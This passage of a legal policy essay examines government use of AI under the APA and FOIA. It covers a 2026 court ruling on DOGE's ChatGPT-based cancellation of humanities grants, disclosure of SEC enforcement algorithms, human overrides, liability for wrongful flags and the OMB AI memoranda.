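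His article is part of a symposium on AI and the APA in *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The contributors' opinions vary widely. The blog's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* quotes one who would give algorithms a larger role in officials' work and another who thinks the comment process assumes specifically human intelligence.

Ascher and Lewis, who also wrote for the symposium, argue that the APA requires people to take a real part in making a rule. Under the statute, agencies must act after "consideration" of the comments, and an official who approves a draft after 12 minutes has arguably given them very little. They add that courts already make agencies defend the mathematical models behind their rules. By the same logic, an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted a language model and why it trusted the output.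 They also worry about prejudgment, since a model instructed to justify a repeal may be unable to produce a response that accepts a valid objection. They concede that, as far as they know, nobody has ever met the demanding legal test for disqualifying an official with a closed mind.

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect less scrutiny from courts. They think a judge is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the agency supports its final rule with evidence, answers the main comments and explains the rule coherently, unless something else raises suspicion that it relied too much on AI. Agencies often pay contractors to read and summarize comments, and they largely settle their rules before the comments arrive. Jones and Ünel still advise caution. An agency that asks a model for three possible standards and chooses among them may be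 safer than one that adopts a single suggestion without further explanation.

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that judges should review a rule more closely when Congress has left the agency more value judgments to make, when the agency uses AI to draft or analyze rather than to retrieve facts, or when the rule affects rights or safety. This seems sensible, but a judge can apply it only after finding out what the AI did.

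For that reason, Jones and Ünel probably predict more accurately what will happen to a well-written rule. Ascher and Lewis's proposed minimum is a plausible reading of the statute, but challengers would need evidence that officials had barely read the rule, and the rule itself is unlikely to provide any.

### The 2026 ruling on the humanities grants

Such evidence did come out in a case about grants, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million. In the Tech Policy Press article *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) treats the resulting decision as a warning about AI-drafted rules.

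The trial judge, McMahon (2026), recounted in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that two DOGE employees with no background in the humanities ran the process. One of them pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define DEI, and he limited each answer to 120 characters. ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI. Neither man read the grant applications. The agency's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, tried to save some of the grants, but the two employees overruled him.

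On May 7, 2026, McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment because the government had punished viewpoints it disliked. She also held that they violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but she replied that ChatGPT was its "chosen instrument" and that classifications produced by AI become the government's own when it adopts them.

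Part of her evidence on equal protection came from comparing two of ChatGPT's answers, as a driver could do with a published grid. ChatGPT had answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no for a reading program for veterans in West Texas. She also quoted *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month, which said that the Constitution "almost never permits" government to discriminate by race. The decision makes Coglianese and Lehr's argument harder to win now than in 2017.

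The ruling does not settle how the APA applies to reasons written by AI, because McMahon left the APA claims undecided. Recent Supreme Court orders had put her power to hear them in doubt, and the other grounds gave the grantees the same relief. More careful use of ChatGPT would not have saved the cancellations. Even if the two men had read every application and then applied the same test, they would still have been punishing viewpoints without any authority to act. Ascher concludes that plans to hand regulatory decisions to language models "will not work", which may prove right but goes well beyond what the court decided.

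An earlier order in the same case is more relevant to rulemaking. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that review under the APA requires everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, and she ordered the government to produce the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, along with the first account of how DOGE had used ChatGPT. The grantees had an obvious reason to press for more, since they had received form letters with almost no information about their projects. But a rule usually comes with a long published explanation, so a judge might see less need to order the agency to produce more documents.

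## Disclosing the algorithm and answering for its errors

The humanities grantees found out how the government had used ChatGPT because they had lost their grants and could sue. But someone an algorithm flags for investigation may never learn of it. Agencies also have a stronger reason for secrecy in enforcement, since disclosing how they look for lawbreakers can help lawbreakers hide. Bell gives this conflict between disclosure and enforcement only a few sentences in his 2021 essay, but he has written a good deal about it when discussing FOIA cases that do not involve algorithms.

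### Secret law and evasion

Bell describes ARTEMIS, a tool the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) developed to find people who repeatedly trade on inside information. Companies must file a form called an 8-K when something important, such as the firing of a chief executive, happens between their regular reports. As Engstrom and colleagues explained in 2020, software classified these forms by the kind of event and its significance, and a trained model picked out events and market movements that might deserve investigation. An SEC examiner reviewed the results. If the examiner suspected insider trading, staff asked brokers for records of who had traded the stock. A second model then looked for anomalies in those records and in records from earlier requests.

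Suppose the second model flags any account that buys shares within ten days before a surprise announcement at three unrelated companies. If the SEC published this criterion, a corrupt banker could trade on two tips and stop, or buy eleven days ahead. Insider trading would still be illegal, but the banker would only have to avoid meeting the criterion. Bell warns of this danger when he writes that published enforcement criteria may become "the effective rule" in place of the law.

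He adds that disclosing a complex algorithm could favor wealthy and sophisticated firms. A hedge fund could pay specialists to run its trading plans through a published model, which a small investor could not do. But secrecy also favors people with inside knowledge. In *Knight First Amendment Institute v. United States Citizenship & Immigration Services*, a 2022 Notice & Comment blog post on an immigration case, he points out that the law officials apply can differ from the law on the books, and that people who know the difference can exploit it. A bank that hires former SEC staff may already know roughly what the software looks for. So concern about inequality does not clearly favor either disclosure or secrecy.

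Bell cites a dissenting judge, Ferguson, who complained in 1986 that courts could not distinguish the risk of evasion from the prospect of better compliance. In both cases people read the criteria and change what they do, and the result probably depends on how closely a criterion is tied to the violation. If a factory learns that inspectors target plants with broken filters, it can avoid inspection by repairing its filters, which improves compliance. If inspectors target plants that order unusual amounts of printer paper, because a model found that such plants pollute more, the factory can order less paper and go on polluting. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for nonintuitive correlations, which are also the ones people would most want to question.

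The 2022 post draws a rough line between law and methods of detection. People are "surely entitled to know the law regarding their entitlements", but publishing how government detects lies and violations can defeat the law. The public should still be able to debate detection methods, such as monitoring social media, in general terms. On this view, a model that decides whether the warehouse worker gets disability benefits looks like law, and ARTEMIS looks like detection. The SEC could tell the public that it searches trading records for repeated, well-timed purchases without publishing the cutoffs.

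### What FOIA would release

When someone requests records about an algorithm under FOIA, the company that supplied the software may object. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outsiders. For information that the government had compelled a company to supply, courts until 2019 generally asked whether release would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make such information harder to obtain in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about individual grocery stores' food stamp revenue. It held that information can be confidential if the business customarily keeps it private, and did not decide whether the government must also have promised secrecy.

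A software company that guards its code would easily meet this standard. Bell concludes that FOIA "probably allows" agencies to withhold proprietary algorithms, and that they may feel compelled to do so. Part of the pressure comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that limits what officials may release. He explained in an earlier Notice & Comment post, *Food Marketing Institute*, that a company can sue to stop a release that would violate the Act.

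However, the exemption covers only information that comes from outside the government, as Bell stresses in the same post. An appeals court had ruled in 2010 that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to hide its loans to banks, because those records described its own actions. Bell does not apply this reasoning to algorithms in the post, but by the same logic an agency could not call a model confidential commercial information if its own staff had built it from the agency's own files. That limit would have covered many of the tools in the 2020 study, since Engstrom and colleagues found that agency staff had built 84 of them, or 53 percent.

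That share is a poor guide to language models, which agencies often get from companies such as Google and OpenAI. But an agency may write its own instructions to a model, and these can reveal more about its criteria than the model's code would. In the humanities case, the question whether a grant related "at all to DEI" revealed much more about the criteria than the billions of numbers inside ChatGPT would have.

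Congress added another limit in 2016, requiring agencies to release even exempt information unless the law forbids disclosure or they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In 2019 Bell predicted that this would send courts back to asking what kind of harm exemption 4 is meant to prevent. An appeals court did roughly that in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), holding that an agency can meet the requirement by showing foreseeable commercial or financial harm to the company. Pollack and Singh (2023), in *Foreseeable Harm*, ask whether the law has returned to where it was before *Argus Leader*. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, also sees two later appeals-court rulings as a way to soften *Argus Leader*.

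The other likely objection is that release would help people break the law. Agencies once had a broad exemption for internal rules whose release would create that risk, but the Supreme Court rejected it in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). They now rely mainly on exemption 7(E), which covers only records compiled for law enforcement. ARTEMIS should qualify, but a model that decides ordinary disability claims seems less likely to. The appeals court in the immigration case accepted that some eligibility decisions might not count as law enforcement. The warehouse worker may therefore have a better claim to see the disability model than a stock trader has to see ARTEMIS.

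Even for law enforcement records, courts disagree about what an agency must prove. Exemption 7(E) lists "techniques and procedures", then "guidelines", then a condition about the risk of evasion. Courts are divided on whether that condition applies to techniques, as the Department of Justice acknowledges in its *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*. In the immigration case, the court held that it applies only to guidelines. The court also defined techniques broadly enough to include the triggers for using them, and cited an earlier ruling that let the government withhold advice to tax investigators to look closely at businesses that deal in cash. Following that advice is a simple version of what a model does when it flags a suspicious pattern.

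Bell thought it reasonable to keep the immigration records secret, since they included questions meant to identify terrorists. But he objected to reading the exemption as blanket permission to hide techniques, especially when officials might use them against some groups more than others. He argued that the 2016 law would require agencies to show some harm anyway, and that the harm would usually be the risk of evasion. For an algorithm, this would mean asking which parts could help someone escape detection. Disclosing which databases the SEC searches might be harmless, even if disclosing the cutoffs would not be.

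A requester who wins a FOIA case may still not get an explanation. In *FOIA and Data-Driven Journalism*, a 2026 Notice & Comment post, Bell notes that FOIA does not require agencies to create records. If nobody at an agency has worked out why an opaque model rejects certain applicants, the agency has no explanation to release. FOIA also would not require the agency to rerun the warehouse worker's file with a different hearing office, because the result would be a new record.

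### Disclosure without a FOIA request

Bell later worked on a related problem, that people cannot ask for rules they do not know exist. ACUS commissioned him and four other law professors, including Coglianese, to study how agencies disclose their legal materials. Their report proposed seventeen changes to federal statutes. In *Enhancing Public Access to Agency Law* (2024), Bell, Coglianese and colleagues reduce these to one principle, that agencies should post online all the legal materials they would have to release on request. They would also let people sue agencies that fail to do so. Bell and Coglianese agree on this, though they disagree about how much explanation an algorithm needs.

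ACUS adopted most of the proposals in June 2023. It dropped the one on opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, according to *Affirmatively Disclosing Agency Legal Materials*, an article by the same five professors in The Regulatory Review. They had also suggested letting agencies exempt some repetitive documents from posting, but only after notice and comment. ACUS kept the exemption in a different form and dropped the notice-and-comment requirement, a change the professors called regrettable.

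The 2024 essay does not mention algorithms, so applying it to them is an inference. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) defines legal materials broadly, to include documents that create, explain or apply people's legal rights and duties or that concern how an agency enforces them. A manual with instructions for staff to deny claims that score below 40 would fit that definition well. The model that produces the score is a harder case, because it may contain nothing a person could read as a rule. Posting its code might satisfy the principle even if the warehouse worker could learn almost nothing from it.

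The principle would not make ARTEMIS public either. The five professors took FOIA's exemptions as given and took no position on how broad they should be, so a record that an agency may lawfully withhold from a requester would stay off its website too.

People can also ask about AI while an agency is making a rule. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment that his organization, Governing for Impact, filed on a proposed federal personnel rule. It asked whether the agency had used AI, and if so, which product and prompts it used, what output it got, and how staff checked the results. The APA already requires agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule. Ascher concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI. But he thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure,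 while FOIA requires no such explanation. This method only works if someone suspects that the agency used AI or asks routinely.

### Who controls the model

An agency has to decide whether an algorithm's results will bind the officials who use it. If the results are binding, Bell expects the agency to need far fewer line officials and those who remain to lose status. He doubts that the agency head could say precisely what policy an opaque model applies, so replacing officials who can resist orders with software may not give the head more control. At best, the head would depend on data specialists to interpret the model.

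Those specialists can make policy through what may look like technical adjustments. Lowering the score at which ARTEMIS flags an account, for example, would catch more insider traders but also expose more innocent people to investigation. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that when a system's design involves policy decisions, agencies should stop treating it as a purchase and use procedures that call for expert reasons and public participation. An agency head can at least set the cutoff and record the reason for it, even if nobody can fully explain the score.

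If the algorithm is only advisory, the agency must decide when officials may override it. Bell, citing Huq, sees "reason to believe" that overrides will not improve on the algorithm's results. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. Officials overrule it 100 times, correcting 40 of its mistakes but reversing 60 decisions that were right. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 120. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce errors only if officials are right more than half the time when they disagree with the model. Officials who are less accurate than the model overall could still meet that condition if they could tell which of its decisions were likely to be wrong.

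Bell argues that an official can't judge when to step in without knowing how much weight the model gave each factor. Suppose the warehouse worker's file includes a scan showing severe damage to her spine, but the model recommends a denial. An official who thinks the scan should count for more has to know how much it already counted, or she may count it twice. The SEC's investigators had a similar problem. Engstrom and colleagues reported that the investigators demanded to know why software had labelled certain investment advisers "high risk".

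But an official can correct some kinds of mistakes without knowing the weights. If the scan arrived after the model ran, the official only needs to know that the model did not have it. The official who helped Catherine Taylor, the woman in Huq's example, only had to discover that the background check was wrong. An agency could allow overrides, with written reasons, for missing evidence, mistaken identity and similar errors, and be much stricter about overrides based on a general feeling that the model is wrong. This would help with Bell's other worry, that overrides will bring back the inconsistent decisions the algorithm was supposed to remove.

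Bell expects opaque models to also make it harder for Congress and the White House to supervise agencies. Agencies will struggle to convince members of Congress or the White House budget office (OMB) that their decisions are sound. Fine distinctions between similar applicants will look arbitrary to these overseers, and probably even more so to the public. Congress can always change the statute, but correcting a policy is hard when the agency cannot state what the policy is.

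### When the algorithm flags the wrong person

Bell does not propose a rule of liability for an algorithm's mistakes, a system of compensation or a right of appeal. The omission matters more in enforcement than in the disability case, where the worker can already challenge a denial. Suppose ARTEMIS flags a nurse who happened to buy shares in three companies shortly before takeovers. The SEC obtains her trading records and questions her, she spends thousands of dollars on a lawyer, and a year later the agency drops the matter. She has no decision to appeal and no right to compensation.

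Bell reports the law behind this result without defending it. He cites court decisions from the early 1970s for the rule that a fruitless investigation is generally not a legal harm. The rule also covers the cost of defending against an unsuccessful case. Engstrom and Ho (2019) take the burden more seriously than those courts did, and headed their discussion of securities enforcement "Process as Punishment".

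The rule was easier to accept when investigators had to find each suspect themselves. Agencies are interested in algorithms partly because they often have to oversee more firms and products without more resources, a problem that ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) describes. Software can produce many more suspects. Suppose 100 of 100,000 traders are breaking the law, and a model flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the others. It would flag 999 innocent traders, more than nine in ten of the people on its list. Protecting them then depends on how carefully an examiner checks the list before anyone contacts a broker or a suspect.

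A mistake may also affect later investigations. Since ARTEMIS compared new trading records with those from earlier requests, the nurse's records could become part of the next search. The SEC could reduce the harm by marking which cases it had cleared. It could also publish how many flagged people it investigated and how many it charged, which would show the public how often the system was wrong without helping anyone evade it. Bell and his co-authors suggested publishing aggregate data as a substitute for posting repetitive documents, but it would also work well here.

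None of this would settle who pays for an algorithm's errors. According to Bloomberg Law, the 2020 study listed liability for AI among the issues agencies must address.

### The White House memoranda

The executive branch has since supplied some of the safeguards that Bell left out. In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, its main memorandum on agencies' use of AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) treats M-25-21 and its Biden-era predecessor as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into working procedures.

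The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. They must also train staff, provide safeguards so that people can intervene, and stop using systems that do not comply, according to the National Law Review. Bell's doubts about overrides apply to the duty of human oversight, because an official who sees only a score and a recommendation has little basis for intervening.

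On appeals, the memorandum goes well beyond Bell's essay. Under it, agencies should give people harmed by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, without unnecessary paperwork, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. If a model largely determined the warehouse worker's denial, she should be able to have a person review it. The nurse is in a weaker position because the SEC could argue that the examiner's judgment, not the software's output, was the principal basis for investigating her, and that an investigation does not determine her rights.

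The memorandum also requires agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. Under OMB's instructions for the 2025 lists, they must report each high-impact use individually, even when the software is a common commercial product. An agency that waives a required safeguard must publish the waiver and a justification. These lists help people find out that a system exists, which is the problem Bell and his co-authors worked on, but they are much less useful for learning the criteria the system applies. The statute that requires the lists exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as OMB (2024) confirmed when it declined to change those exemptions.

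Agencies had a year to document that they were following the required practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. That put the deadline in April 2026, and the gaps Brookings found in the 2025 inventories suggest that many agencies had much left to do. The duties are also easier to change than a statute. The Biden administration issued its memorandum in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it just over a year later.
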